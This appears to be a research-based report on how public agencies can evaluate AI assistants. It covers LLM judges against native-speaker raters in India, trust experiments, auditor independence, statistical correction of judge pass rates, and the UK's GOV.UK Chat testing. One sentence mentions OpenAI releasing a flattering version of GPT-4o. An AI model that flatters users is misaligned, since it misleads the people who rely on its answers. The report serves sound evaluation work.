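Local people can help write the tests as well as grade the answers. Hamna, Bhat and colleagues (2026), in *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up*, did both in India in mid-2025. They interviewed five health organisations about what people ask, then paid 15 native speakers of Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam to write 810 questions. Translating an English medical exam would not produce questions like theirs. One came from someone with dengue fever who had heard that eating papaya leaves would help and asked if it was true. Another asked what to do when the older women at home say that a baby should be breastfed immediately after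 birth but the hospital's doctors prevent it.

Three language models answered the questions. The answers were rated for clarity, helpfulness, accuracy and completeness by 23 native speakers and two LLM judges, GPT-4o and the Indian model Sarvam-M. The judges gave nearly everything top marks, while the native speakers' scores were lower and more varied. The two judges' scores had a correlation of about 0.40 with each other, but only about 0.13 with the human scores, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. An agency that compared the judges only with each other would have had some reason to trust their scores, but much less after comparing them with the native speakers' ratings.

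Noise in the human ratings may explain part of the difference. Dividing a correlation by the square root of the human scores' ICC estimates what it would be without that noise. Even with an ICC as low as 0.2, the judges' correlation with people would rise only to about 0.29, still below their correlation with each other. Newer judges may also be better at these languages.

In direct comparisons, people preferred Qwen3's answers, but GPT-4o ranked Sarvam-M's higher. A health service that used GPT-4o to choose between the two models would have picked the one its users liked less.

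The human raters may still have been wrong, since they were not clinicians and rated accuracy by their general impression. As with ChatGPT's thumbs-up button, some may have preferred a pleasant answer to a medically correct one. Hamna and colleagues had good reason to trust native speakers on whether an answer was clear and practical, but a health service would also need clinicians who speak the language to check that the answers are medically correct.

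Local knowledge can be cheap compared with expert review. The question writers earned 10 rupees per question, so all 810 questions cost 8,100 rupees, or roughly $100, not counting recruitment, training and staff time. At the consulting rate in the Wisconsin study, $100 would pay for about 20 minutes of a physician's time.

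## Whose verdict do people trust?

Trust is what people believe about a check, while trustworthiness is how reliable the check is. Error rates measure trustworthiness, but an agency can't tell from them whether applicants will believe the result or whether caseworkers will rely on an assistant that has passed. In several experiments, people trusted an AI system somewhat more when they heard that a person was involved, whereas certificates and general assurances did little to raise trust. In surveys, large majorities want someone other than the developer to test AI.

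### Experiments on who did the checking

Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025), in *Formal verification for robo-advisors*, came close to testing directly whether people care who or what checked an AI system. They asked 520 people in Germany to imagine inheriting €100,000 and decide how much of it to let a bank's adviser invest. Each participant was randomly assigned one of four advisers. The first was an AI with no information about testing. The second was an AI certified by TÜV, a German inspection body best known for checking cars. The third was an AI that a computer had mathematically proved to work correctly. The fourth was a certified human.

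| Adviser | Average trust (1 to 5) | Average investment | Median investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, no information about testing | 3.16 | €51,673 | €50,000 |
| AI, certified by TÜV | 3.06 | €54,454 | €50,000 |
| AI, proved correct by computer | 3.04 | €56,020 | €65,000 |
| Certified human | 3.27 | €59,696 | €62,500 |

Neither kind of check raised trust. The published figures imply a 95 percent confidence interval of about −0.3 to +0.1 points for the certificate's effect and almost the same interval for the proof's, so a large benefit from either is unlikely. The median investment was highest for the AI with the proof, but the averages were closer together, and the differences among the three AI advisers could easily be due to chance. Participants gave the human adviser about €8,000 more than the AI with no information, a small effect of 0.27 standard deviations.

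The descriptions may have weakened the labels' effect. Participants read that the TÜV certificate did not ensure that the AI functioned correctly, and that the proof did not guarantee appropriate standards and processes. Most companies would not advertise those limits so plainly. No group had an adviser that had passed both checks, so the experiment provides no evidence about hybrid evaluation.

The adviser's results affected participants' trust more than labels did. At the end, participants learned that the adviser had either gained 10 percent a year for five years or lost 3 percent a year, and this changed their trust substantially. Trust in a benefits agency's assistant will probably also depend more on its answers than on any certificate at launch.

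*Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of public attitudes, describes a 2023 online experiment in Belgium in which telling citizens about ethical AI had little effect on their trust or their support for the policy. Their existing trust in government and AI, and their worries about privacy, were better predictors.

Learning that a person checked the output seems to affect trust more. *Ties of Trust* (2025) tested a language-model tool for analysing political speech, and participants trusted it significantly more when people validated its results. Learning that the validators were data journalists did not increase trust further, and one participant doubted that people can judge politics objectively. *In AI We Trust?* (2019) found that participants trusted an AI's decisions more if people had trained it than if automated methods had. When a human made the decision, who or what had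 trained the AI made no difference. People may therefore want a human involved in the process without minding much at which stage. Some respondents in *What Motivates People to Trust 'AI' Systems?* (2024) reasoned this way, trusting a system more if any human created or evaluated its output.

The wording of a label can also affect trust. *Label Over Logic?* (2026) measured people's trust in commenters labelled as human, AI or a mixture. Average trust was 3.69 for "Human", 3.39 for "Human+AI", 3.06 for "AI+Human" and 2.93 for "AI". The difference between the last two could be chance, so listing the human second added little or no trust. These labels described who wrote a comment, not who checked a system, but if the effect carries over, an agency could gain trust by describing the same hybrid evaluation as "expert review supported by AI" instead of "AI grading with expert review".

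People don't always want more human involvement. *Citizens' acceptance of Artificial Intelligence in public services* (Horvath, James and colleagues, 2023) reports a pre-registered UK experiment on AI systems that process immigration visas and parking permits. More human involvement tended to raise acceptance, but for parking permits respondents preferred limited human input to substantial human discretion. Parking permits depend on fairly simple rules, so people may see an official's discretion as a chance for unequal treatment. Many questions about benefits also have one correct answer, and applicants may care less about a human check on those than on a judgement about hardship.

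### Who should do the testing?

Surveys mostly ask who should test AI, not whether people or software should do the grading. Vigers and Lall's *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* reported a 2025 Gallup survey of US adults. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) covered 1,690 US adults in June 2026, and the policy group AIPI's *AI Toplines* (2026) covered 1,007 likely US voters in the same month. The largest is University of Melbourne and KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025), with more than 48,000 people in 47 countries.

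| Survey | What people said |
|---|---|
| Vigers and Lall | 72% want independent experts to run safety tests, 48% the government, 37% each company |
| Verasight | 89% support independent review of the most powerful systems before release, and 89% support publishing safety-test results |
| AIPI | 65% prefer compulsory government review and 22% voluntary review; 62% prefer government-led standards and 24% company-led ones |
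| University of Melbourne and KPMG | 84% would be more willing to trust a system if people could intervene, 84% if someone monitored its accuracy, 74% if an independent third party assured it |

The Gallup figures are the clearest evidence that independence matters. Respondents could evidently choose more than one tester, and almost twice as many chose independent experts as chose the companies. In the Melbourne survey, however, independent assurance came last of eight safeguards, ten points below human intervention. The two surveys used different questions, and a person can think that independent experts should run the tests without expecting the experts' approval to change how much they trust the product. KPMG, which part-funded the Melbourne survey, sells assurance services, so a bias in its favour would have raised the figure for independent assurance.

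It is also easy to agree with a safeguard in a survey. All eight safeguards in the Melbourne survey drew between 74 and 86 percent agreement, and few people would object to accuracy checks or clear accountability when the question mentions no downside. In the German experiment, where people had to react to a particular certificate, the certificate had almost no effect. An agency should pay for an outside test mainly because the test might find faults, since the evidence that it will increase public trust is weak.

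Verasight asked which was better placed to determine whether a model was safe, the US government or the AI company Anthropic. 56 percent of respondents said they didn't know enough to have an opinion, 30 percent chose the government and 14 percent chose Anthropic.

In the American surveys, government is a check on private companies. A benefits agency that tests its own assistant is in the company's position, and the public may discount its verdict in the same way. In the Melbourne survey, 40 percent of people had low confidence in their government to develop and use AI in the public's interest. People had much more confidence in universities and research institutions, so an agency might gain some credibility by having a university design or repeat part of its evaluation.

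### What staff and officials make of the results

Staff are divided on whether to trust AI work that nobody has checked. *Usable Is Not Enough* (2026) asked 63 people who had briefly tried an AI tool for reviewing research how far they trusted its summaries without human checking. Trust was low for 30 percent, neutral for 35 percent and high for 35 percent. High trust was somewhat more common among non-researchers (43.5 percent), who are less able to spot mistakes, than among researchers (30 percent), but the difference could be due to chance.

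Professionals may also trust a system because they know who built it. Szymanski et al. studied a university's teaching chatbot and found that experts were comfortable contributing because their own colleagues led the project. One expert said that knowing the designers would give the tool credibility with lecturers, unlike something that "some company somewhere made".

The team's checks on the chatbot only partly matched this trust. The experts helped to write the criteria but found it tedious to read and rate whole conversations, and the developers took over. The developers reasoned that the workshops had taught them how an expert would apply the criteria. They adjusted the LLM judge's prompt until its rankings agreed more closely with the human ones. The technical lead still called the judge "kind of a black box" when it gave no reasons, and said that adding to the prompt could change the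 scores. A lecturer who heard that teaching experts had evaluated the chatbot could easily overestimate how many of its answers they had read.

Even when staff trust the evaluators, they may want different things evaluated. In *From Values to Benchmarks*, seven experts at the City of Amsterdam rated ten criteria for choosing a language model, and 429 users of the city's internal chatbot answered similar questions. Six of the seven experts gave inclusion the top score. The users put quality and factual accuracy well ahead of everything else, and rated inclusion and sustainability much lower than the experts did. The researchers suggest that users concentrate on finishing their tasks and may not know about the wider risks. Users may also care more about accuracy because they see wrong answers every day and the experts don't. In either case, a good result on bias would not reassure a caseworker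 who wants to know whether the benefit amounts are right.

The Amsterdam team also interviewed 18 people, including managers and policymakers, about how they choose models. Most could not connect a benchmark score with their own work, and even technical staff did not know common tests such as MMLU, a large set of knowledge questions. Some said raw scores would tempt them to pick the top model even if another worked as well in practice and suited the city's values better. The city now shows quality on a colour-coded scale from 1 to 5. This is easier to read, but two models with nearly equal scores can fall on opposite sides of a boundary and look further apart than they are.

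An official who has to sign a release needs to know the likely consequences. The Mayo judge's 93 percent agreement with physicians is hard to act on. It is more useful to know that, if 2 percent of answers were bad, the judge would let through an estimated two bad answers in every 1,000.

Agencies can also ask the public what they would accept. Nesta, a British innovation charity, plans to involve members of the public in assessing two government AI tools, partly to give staff confidence that the tools match public values. It has not yet reported results.

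### How independent are outside auditors?

Outside auditors should provide the independence that survey respondents ask for, but few rules govern who may call an AI check an audit. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of research on AI audits, found that most of the audits lacked an external, independent auditor. More than half of the documents did not specify who the auditor was, and fewer than 5 percent referred to an established standard or certification. In American aviation, third-party auditors must complete training in a recognised quality standard. Over 66 percent of the AI audits were concepts or proposals, so the figures describe a young field of research better than they describe what audit firms do.

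*Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI* (2021) argues that an audit can contribute to trust only if people trust the auditor and failure has real consequences. Auditors therefore need incentives to report accurately and protection when they raise concerns. An agency can apply this to its contracts by asking who pays the evaluator, who can stop publication and what happens if the system fails. METR's review of Anthropic's risk report would get a mixed result, because Anthropic had the power to veto publication but removed nothing.

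Professionals interviewed for *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025), a study of labels for AI systems, preferred labels from an unbiased third party. But some worried that technical measurements would overwhelm or bore the public. Publishing an evaluation in full may therefore affect public trust mostly by allowing journalists and researchers to find its mistakes.

### The secret tests under Executive Order 14409

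The US government's tests of advanced AI have little of either independence or openness. In June 2026, Executive Order 14409 set up a voluntary system for assessing how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) explains how it works:

1. National security agencies develop classified tests and a classified threshold.
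2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models meet the threshold and so count as "covered frontier models".
3. The government asks the developers of those models for access for up to 30 days before they release them to "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure.

The White House finalised the testing framework in August but had still not published it on 10 September, according to CBS News (2026).

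There are plausible security reasons for keeping the tests secret. Attackers could use a detailed test of hacking ability to learn which methods work, and a published threshold to learn which models are worth stealing. Developers could also train a model to do well or badly on questions they had seen, which would make the result meaningless. These reasons apply to the test questions and perhaps the threshold, but they are much weaker reasons to withhold who makes the decision, how a developer can challenge it, or how trusted partners qualify.

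The Federation mainly objects that the NSA's director has authority over both the standard and the verdict, with no outside expert to catch errors. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, act as assessors. These centres already have secure facilities and technical staff, and they do not depend on AI developers for money because their outside work is restricted. Federal agencies would still make the final decision. The Federation also wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners.

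This would add an expert check without revealing the classified tests. It would also take extra time and money, which the Federation considers manageable because the centres already work under government contracts. The proposal is weaker on independence from government, because the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, would choose the assessors and already has contracts with them. The assessors could catch a technical mistake but might hesitate to contradict their sponsor in public, and the public would still have to trust the result without being able to check it.

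The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), the government's civilian testing centre within the Commerce Department, has also become somewhat less independent of politics. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three senior CAISSI officials would move to the White House and report to its science and cybersecurity directors. A White House official had mentioned coordination problems.

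ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported in November that, according to two former officials, the White House had recently asked CAISI's officials to report informally to one of its offices. In August, members of Congress had begun asking why the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Critics fear that political pressure could alter or mute its findings to suit the technology industry. Others think closer ties to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money.

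A change in reporting lines doesn't show that anyone has altered a finding, and a better-funded centre might do better tests. But since CAISSI no longer publishes its reports, outsiders have little chance of noticing if its findings change. The same article contrasts this with car safety, where government researchers crash cars and share the data with the public. A carmaker or an independent engineer can dispute a crash-test result. Outsiders can't examine the grading in CAISSI's unpublished tests, so it hardly matters to them whether people or software did it.

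### What a human signature adds

If people trust a system more because a human checked it, an agency can raise trust by having someone sign off, even if that person changes nothing. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) warns that human approval of individual decisions turns into rubber-stamping when there are too many to consider. It describes an experiment by Green and Chen (2019) in which people made pretrial decisions with or without an algorithm's risk score. The score did not make their decisions more accurate, and in some conditions it widened racial disparities, because participants anchored on the number. The experiment concerned single decisions about defendants, but a reviewer who approves an LLM judge's verdicts before release could anchor on them in the same way.

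A sincere review can also be too small to justify the trust it earns. Suppose that 2 percent of an assistant's answers are bad and an expert reads 50 of them. The sample has a 36 percent chance of containing no bad answers (0.98⁵⁰). Reviewers in the teaching-video experiment missed 56 percent of the planted errors. If the expert misses bad answers at the same rate, the chance of finding none rises to about 64 percent. The agency could then truthfully announce that an expert had reviewed the assistant and found no errors. OpenAI likewise released the flattering version of GPT-4o after its staff had talked with it.

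A signature is more informative if it comes with a short statement of what the reviewer did. The statement could give the number of answers the reviewer read, how the agency chose them, whether the reviewer saw the judge's verdict first, and how many planted errors the reviewer caught. It should also include whether the reviewer had the authority to stop the release. Most applicants will never read the statement, but a journalist, auditor or legal aid lawyer can. An official who has to sign one will also find it harder to approve a system after a quick look.

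## How can a small human sample correct a large automated run?

If people score a random sample of the answers that an automated judge has scored, the average difference between the two sets of scores can correct the judge's average for the whole run. In good conditions, 65 human reviews and 2,000 automated ones estimate a pass rate as precisely as 200 human reviews alone. For a system close to release, the reduction in human reviews is usually much smaller.

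### The weakness of a one-off validation

Teams often collect expert ratings for whatever answers are easy to obtain and, if the automated judge's ratings agree well enough, rely on the judge alone from then on. Kim objects that this practice discards the human ratings once the judge is accepted, and that teams rarely justify their sample size. A convenient sample may also come from an early prototype or one easy topic, where the judge makes different mistakes than in the full run.

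*Operationalising Multi-Dimensional Evaluation for Conversational Agents* (Kumar, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2026) describes a retailer's system that grades about 50,000 chatbot records a day. Four annotators labelled 12,980 randomly chosen records, and the team used the labels to validate the automated verdicts. Labels like these could also correct the automated judge's averages for the period the records came from.

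An automated judge may need correcting even when it usually agrees with people. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that a judge that agrees with people on 95 percent of answers can still put the pass rate up to five percentage points too high or too low. If it overrates one system and underrates another, the gap between their scores could be off by up to ten points.

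Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, simulated running ordinary significance tests on a judge's raw scores. Such a test should find a difference between two equally good systems about 5 percent of the time. In one simulation with a biased judge, it did so about 37 percent of the time, even though the judge's kappa with people was 0.81. Grading more answers makes this worse, because the confidence interval narrows around the wrong number.

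*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that comparisons between models are more fragile than estimates for a single model, because a judge's error rates can change from one system to the next.

### Correcting the average

In Kim's two-stage design, the judge scores every answer and people then score a random subset. The simplest correction is

corrected pass rate = judge's pass rate on all answers + (people's pass rate − judge's pass rate) on the reviewed answers

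Suppose an automated judge passes 94 percent of 2,000 answers. People review a random 200 of them and accept 181 (90.5 percent), while the judge passed 187 of the same 200 (93.5 percent). The judge's pass rate was three points too high on the reviewed answers, so subtracting three points from 94 gives a corrected pass rate of 91 percent. This is slightly higher than the reviewers' 90.5 percent because the judge passed a smaller share of the sample than of the full run, which suggests that the 200 answers were slightly worse than the rest.

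To see why the estimate is valid even with a poor judge, write *H* for people's average score and *J* for the judge's, and rearrange the terms:

estimate = *H*(sample) + [*J*(all) − *J*(sample)]

Because the sample is random, *J*(sample) equals *J*(all) on average, so the bracket averages zero. The remaining term, *H*(sample), equals on average the score people would have given if they had read every answer. This holds even if the judge is wrong. For example, if the judge passes every answer, the bracket is exactly zero and the estimate is the average human score on the sample.

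Statisticians call Kim's version "doubly robust" because it stays valid if either the prediction of human scores or the assumed chance of reviewing each answer is correct. The team knows those chances because it set them. But it must choose the answers at random, because if reviewers skip long or confusing ones, the bracket no longer averages zero.

A valid estimate can still be imprecise, because a bad judge adds noise. Multiplying the term in brackets by a weight, usually between 0 and 1, can reduce that noise, and the estimate stays valid for any weight fixed in advance. When the judge has scored far more answers than people have, the best weight is the covariance of the human and judge scores divided by the variance of the judge's scores. This weight is 0 if the judge's scores are uncorrelated with the human scores.

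The weight matters a great deal near release. If the Mayo Clinic's judge kept its error rates on a system with only 2 percent bad answers, it would disagree with physicians on about 5.5 percent of answers, mostly through false alarms. The unweighted correction would then have about 2.7 times the variance of the physicians' scores alone, and the best weight would be about 0.25. An agency that used the unweighted correction without checking could pay for thousands of automated verdicts and get a worse estimate than the physicians' scores alone would give.

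The same idea has a longer history in other sciences. *Prediction-powered inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) showed how to combine a few trusted measurements with many machine predictions and still get valid confidence intervals, whatever algorithm made the predictions. In a study of protein structure, the method needed 316 labelled observations to establish a result that would have taken 799 without the predictions. To establish that deforestation had occurred in the Amazon, it needed 21 instead of 35. Intervals that treated the predictions as true measurements missed the right answer in every case the paper examined.

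For an average score, prediction-powered inference and Kim's design are nearly the same method. Angelopoulos and colleagues also cover medians and regression coefficients, while Kim mainly adds a way to plan the number of human reviews. Both methods measure the judge's bias on the system under test and don't divide by a quantity that may be close to zero. They therefore avoid a weakness of correcting with known error rates, the approach used in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025).

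### How many human reviews are enough?

Let *n\** be the number of human reviews an agency would need without a judge. If people's scores have variance σ², the average of *n\** reviews has variance σ²/*n\**. The agency wants to match that precision with fewer reviews, *n*, and *N* answers scored by the judge. Let *R*² be the squared correlation between the judge's scores and people's, which is the share of variation in human scores that the judge's scores predict.

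In the two-stage design, the variance has two parts. The first, σ²/*N*, would remain even if people read all *N* answers, because those answers are only a sample of what users might ask. The second is the penalty for reading only *n* of them, and it depends on the variation that the judge fails to predict:

σ²/*n\** = (σ²/*N*) × [1 + (*N*/*n* − 1) × (1 − *R*²)]

Multiplying both sides by *N*/σ² and solving for *n* gives

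*n* = *N* / (1 + (*N*/*n\** − 1) / (1 − *R*²))

If *n\** = 200, the margin of error is about four points for a pass rate of 90 percent. With *N* = 2,000 and *R*² = 0.7, the number of reviews needed is 2,000 / (1 + 9/0.3) = 2,000/31, or about 65. With *R*² = 0.3, it is about 144. The table shows how this number changes as the judge scores more answers.

| *R*² | 400 answers judged | 2,000 answers judged | 10,000 answers judged | Floor |
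|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| 0.1 | 189 | 182 | 180 | 180 |
| 0.3 | 165 | 144 | 141 | 140 |
| 0.5 | 133 | 105 | 101 | 100 |
| 0.7 | 92 | 65 | 61 | 60 |

At least *n\**(1 − *R*²) human reviews are needed, however many automated verdicts are collected. In this table, going from 2,000 to 10,000 judged answers saves at most four reviews. Beyond a few thousand answers, an agency that wants to save reviewers' time should improve the judge.

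An agency with a fixed budget can rearrange the formula to calculate its effective sample size, which Arawjo gives as *n* / (1 − *R*²(1 − *n*/*N*)). At *R*² = 0.4, 50 human reviews (*n*) combined with 1,000 automatically judged answers (*N*) give about the same precision as 81 human reviews alone.

Arawjo's simulations suggest that a judge becomes worthwhile at an *R*² of about 0.4, where the average gain was 1.57-fold, and isn't worth using below 0.2. For a pass/fail judge, an *R*² of 0.4 corresponds to a kappa of about 0.6. Based on these simulations, Arawjo recommends at least 30 human labels for each system or measure, however good the judge, because the correction is unreliable with very few.

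The formula needs an estimate of *R*² before the main study, and a small or unrepresentative pilot can easily make it too high. A team that plans for an *R*² of 0.7 and collects 65 reviews will get the precision of about 92 reviews instead of 200 if its judge's *R*² is really 0.3. Kim suggests planning with a deliberately low value. Arawjo adds that a team must tune its judge on different answers from the ones it uses for the correction. Even informal changes to the prompt after reading the disagreements would make the judge look better on those answers than it is on the rest.

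All of this assumes that one person's score is correct. If reviewers disagree as often as they did on some of the safety questions described earlier, the design will accurately estimate the average of their scores, but the scores themselves will be unreliable.

### The limit near release

The published counts give the Mayo judge an *R*² of 0.70 with the physicians. That is the favourable case in Kim's example, but the physicians had found fault with 28 percent of the chatbot's replies. The next table keeps the judge's error rates the same and changes only the system's quality, again with 2,000 judged answers and a target of 200 reviews.

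| Share of answers that are bad | Judge agrees with physicians | *R*² | Human reviews needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28% (the Mayo chatbot) | 93.4% | 0.70 | 65 |
| 10% | 94.2% | 0.54 | 97 |
| 2% | 94.5% | 0.21 | 161 |
| 1% | 94.6% | 0.12 | 178 |

Agreement rises slightly while the judge's usefulness collapses, because most of its flags are false alarms when few answers are bad.

Dorner and colleagues prove that if a judge's rate of agreement with people is no higher than the share of the system's answers that are acceptable, *R*² cannot exceed 0.5, so the judge can at most halve the number of human labels needed. This limit applies to every unbiased method that combines human labels on randomly chosen answers with the judge's pass/fail verdicts, as long as the method treats the judge as a black box and agreement is at least 50 percent.

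To see where the limit comes from, suppose that 10 of 100 answers are bad and the judge makes 10 mistakes. If it catches every bad answer, all 10 mistakes are good answers flagged as bad, so half its flags are wrong and *R*² is only 0.44. If some of the mistakes are bad answers it missed, *R*² is even lower.

The limit applies to the last two rows of the table but not to the first two, where the judge agrees with physicians more often than the system is right. If a system is right 98 percent of the time, a judge would have to disagree with people on fewer than 2 percent of answers to cut the labels needed by more than half. Few reference standards are consistent enough to show that a judge disagrees that rarely.

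The limit is easier to exceed when judging is much easier than answering. For example, a judge with the right page of the policy manual may reliably spot a wrong benefit amount that the assistant produced from memory. Dorner and colleagues calculate that a judge making half as many mistakes as the system could, at best, cut the number of labels needed to a quarter. In their experiments on multiple-choice questions, the possible saving from pass/fail verdicts exceeded a factor of two only when leading models judged a far weaker one. Those models date from 2024 or earlier, but the proof doesn't depend on which models an agency uses.

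A judge with many false passes can add very little to a human sample. *The RAT* (von Däniken, Saaro and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o-mini to grade three systems that look up documents before answering questions. The judge's false-pass rate was between 32 and 43 percent. For one system, adding 5,000 answers graded only by the judge to 200 human-labelled answers reduced the average error in the estimated success rate from 2.32 to 2.30 percentage points and narrowed the 95 percent interval from 12.5 to 11.5 points.

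About 35 more human labels would have narrowed the interval as much as the 5,000 automated verdicts did. At the prices in the Wisconsin study, the verdicts would cost $250 and 35 physician readings would cost $1,750. The verdicts could therefore still save money for an agency that already had the automated judge, but they would not justify building one.

### Which answers should people read?

A purely random sample uses many reviews on answers that the judge grades well. Kim considers two groups of 500 answers, with an *R*² of 0.8 in one and 0.3 in the other. Matching the precision of 200 human reviews takes at least 94 reviews, 33 from the first group and 61 from the second. A badly unbalanced plan needs 195 reviews for the same precision, 150 from the first group and 45 from the second.

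But reviewing both groups at the same rate would take about 102 reviews, so the ideal split saves only about eight. The largest saving Kim found was 12.9 percent, when the judge predicted human judgments very well in one group (0.8) and hardly at all in the other (0.1). With values of 0.6 and 0.3, the saving was barely 2 percent. The team also has to weight each group by its share of all the answers, or the heavily reviewed group will distort the average.

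A simpler plan uses the judge's scores only to sort the answers into bands. The team draws a random sample from each band in proportion to its size, then combines the average human scores from the bands. This needs no weight, pilot or estimate of *R*². *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) tested the plan on three collections of human preferences and on 19 question-answering systems. On the preference data, sampling without the bands gave a mean squared error 7 to 62 percent larger than sampling with them. With ten bands, adding the best possible linear correction reduced the error by only another 1 to 5 percent.

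Bands are probably the better choice for a team without a statistician, but each band needs enough reviews. In one of Liu and colleagues' tests, spreading 100 reviews over 40 bands left 30 bands with only two reviews each, and fewer bands worked better.

Liu and colleagues also tried moving reviews away from bands where the judge's ratings seemed certain. This halved the error for one system but increased it by 72 percent for another. In the second case, the judge rated the answers in its top band as almost certain to be supported by their sources, but people agreed for only 77 percent of them. The plan had cut the reviews in that band from 25 to five. Sampling each band in proportion to its size would have prevented this mistake.

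### Sending doubtful answers to people

Correcting the average doesn't change individual verdicts. To fix those, a team can have people review the answers on which the judge is unsure. *End-to-End Chatbot Evaluation with Adaptive Reasoning and Uncertainty Filtering* (Dang, Le and Nguyen, 2026) does this with a chatbot that answers questions about Vietnamese news. The judge breaks each verdict into several steps and gives a confidence for each, and the program multiplies these confidences. If the product falls below a threshold, a person reviews the answer.

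One question was what kind of coins a treasure contained. The reference answer gave the number, the dates and the kings on the coins, but the chatbot mentioned only silver coins. The judge gave confidences of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, which multiply to about 0.1, so the answer went to a person. The human annotators disagreed about whether the answer was complete.

The results depended heavily on the model. With a threshold of 0.4 and up to five steps, a judge based on GPT-4o-mini sent fewer than 30 percent of the 300 answers to people, and these included over 90 percent of its mistakes. A judge based on Gemini 1.5 Pro sent about 45 percent, but these included only about 60 percent of its mistakes.

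The better result is less reassuring for an agency worried about false passes. In the three-step version, the GPT-4o-mini judge mislabelled about a fifth of the correct answers and none of the 30 false ones, so most of the mistakes people could catch were false alarms. A high catch rate on false alarms is little evidence of how often the judge would be unsure when it passes a bad answer.

Routing also makes the human scores unsuitable for measuring the judge's overall accuracy, because people review only the answers it scored with low confidence. Its error rate on those answers will usually be higher than on the rest. Dorner and colleagues note that excluding low-confidence answers can also distort the pass rate if the judge has low confidence more often for one system than another.

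### Passing only what every judge accepts

Another way to choose answers for human review is to send every answer that an LLM jury doesn't accept unanimously. Ullah and Serwadda (2026), in *Vibe Coding on Trial*, tested this rule on 492 database queries written by six AI models. They checked whether each query was correct by running it on ten test databases, then tried every possible jury drawn from the same six models.

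Some single judges accepted almost every correct query but also more than 60 percent of the wrong ones. The best juries of two or three judges also accepted nearly all the correct queries, but they still accepted somewhat under 60 percent of the wrong ones. Juries of four or five accepted fewer wrong queries but rejected more correct ones. Results depended on which judges were on the jury as well as how many, and the best jury for one model's queries was not always the best for another's.

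If three judges made independent mistakes and each passed 10 percent of bad answers, only 0.1 percent of bad answers would pass all three. But, like majority voting, requiring unanimity cannot stop a bad answer that every judge would pass. It also increases false alarms, because if each judge independently rejected 5 percent of good answers, about 14 percent of good answers would be sent to people.

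Both designs help find faults, but both can miss the same kind of wrong answer. Suppose a benefits rule changed last month and the judge's reference page is out of date. The judge will pass the old figure with high confidence, and other judges using the same page will agree, so nothing will flag the answer for human review.

### A random audit of the passes

To correct a large automated run, people can review a random sample of the answers it passed, including the ones it passed confidently and unanimously. Reviewers should not know the verdicts. When Xu and colleagues ran this kind of blind audit on their data-analysis judge, people rejected nearly 10 percent of the answers it had passed.

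Some passed answers may be bad even if an audit finds no faults. If a share *q* of the passed answers is bad, the chance that a random sample of 300 contains no bad ones is (1 − *q*)³⁰⁰. This chance is 5 percent when *q* is about 1 percent, so a sample with no bad answers puts the 95 percent upper limit on *q* at about 1 percent. Three divided by the number of answers audited approximates this limit.

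| Passed answers audited, with no fault found | 95% upper limit on the share that are bad |
|---|---|
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

One fault in 300 would raise the limit to about 1.6 percent, and three faults to about 2.6 percent. These limits hold only if reviewers recognise every fault they read. If they missed 56 percent, as the experts in the teaching-video experiment did with planted errors, the limit after a clean audit of 300 would be about 2.3 percent. An agency can estimate its own reviewers' miss rate by planting errors.

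An audit works well alongside a full review of the judge's flags. In a run of 10,000 answers, 2 percent of them bad, a judge with the Mayo error rates would flag about 710, of which 180 would be bad. If reviewers read all 710 flagged answers and a random 300 of the passes, and find nothing wrong in the 300, they can put the overall share of bad answers between 1.8 and about 2.7 percent. Reading 1,010 answers chosen at random from the whole run would take the same time and give a similar upper limit, about 2.9 percent, but it would find only about 20 bad answers for the developers to fix, compared with 180.

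## How did a national government test its chatbot before release?

The UK government tested GOV.UK Chat for more than two and a half years before opening it to the public. Software compared one version with the next, and people scored samples of real conversations. The government reported 90 percent accuracy but published too little about its methods for outsiders to judge how reliable that figure is.

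The Government Digital Service (GDS), which runs the GOV.UK website, built the assistant to answer questions about subjects such as tax, benefits and driving. When someone asks a question, the system searches the site's published guidance and passes the relevant sections to a language model, which writes an answer with links to the sources.

### From prototype to launch

The Government Digital Service (GDS) had a first prototype of GOV.UK Chat in July 2023, according to its *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026). *The findings of our first generative AI experiment* (GDS, 2024) describes the first trial, which had five phases. The first three were internal, and staff from across government tried to make the system misbehave. A dozen users tried it in the fourth phase, and GDS invited 1,000 to the fifth. Nearly 70 percent of the 157 people surveyed found the answers useful. Experts scored a sample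 of the answers, and GDS concluded that they were not accurate enough for GOV.UK. It also found that some users dismissed the risk of error because they trusted the GOV.UK name.

Two public pilots followed, and Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports their results. GDS then opened the assistant to all users of the GOV.UK app on 26 March 2026, without publicity. It officially launched the assistant on 14 May, when Government Digital Service's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026) reported that performance matched the latest pilot.

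| Stage | Users | Human checks | What GDS did next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private pilot, 2023 | 1,000 invited | Experts scored a sample of answers | Kept developing |
| Web pilot, from 2024 | 10,136, who asked 23,838 questions | Staff scored 1,084 question-answer pairs | Let the assistant ask clarifying questions |
| App pilot, October 2025 | 641, who asked 2,670 questions | GDS reviewed answers to 1,338 in-scope questions | Opened it to all app users |
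| Unpublicised launch, March 2026 | More than 7,800, who asked over 15,000 questions | Staff reviewed cases flagged by software | Launched it officially |

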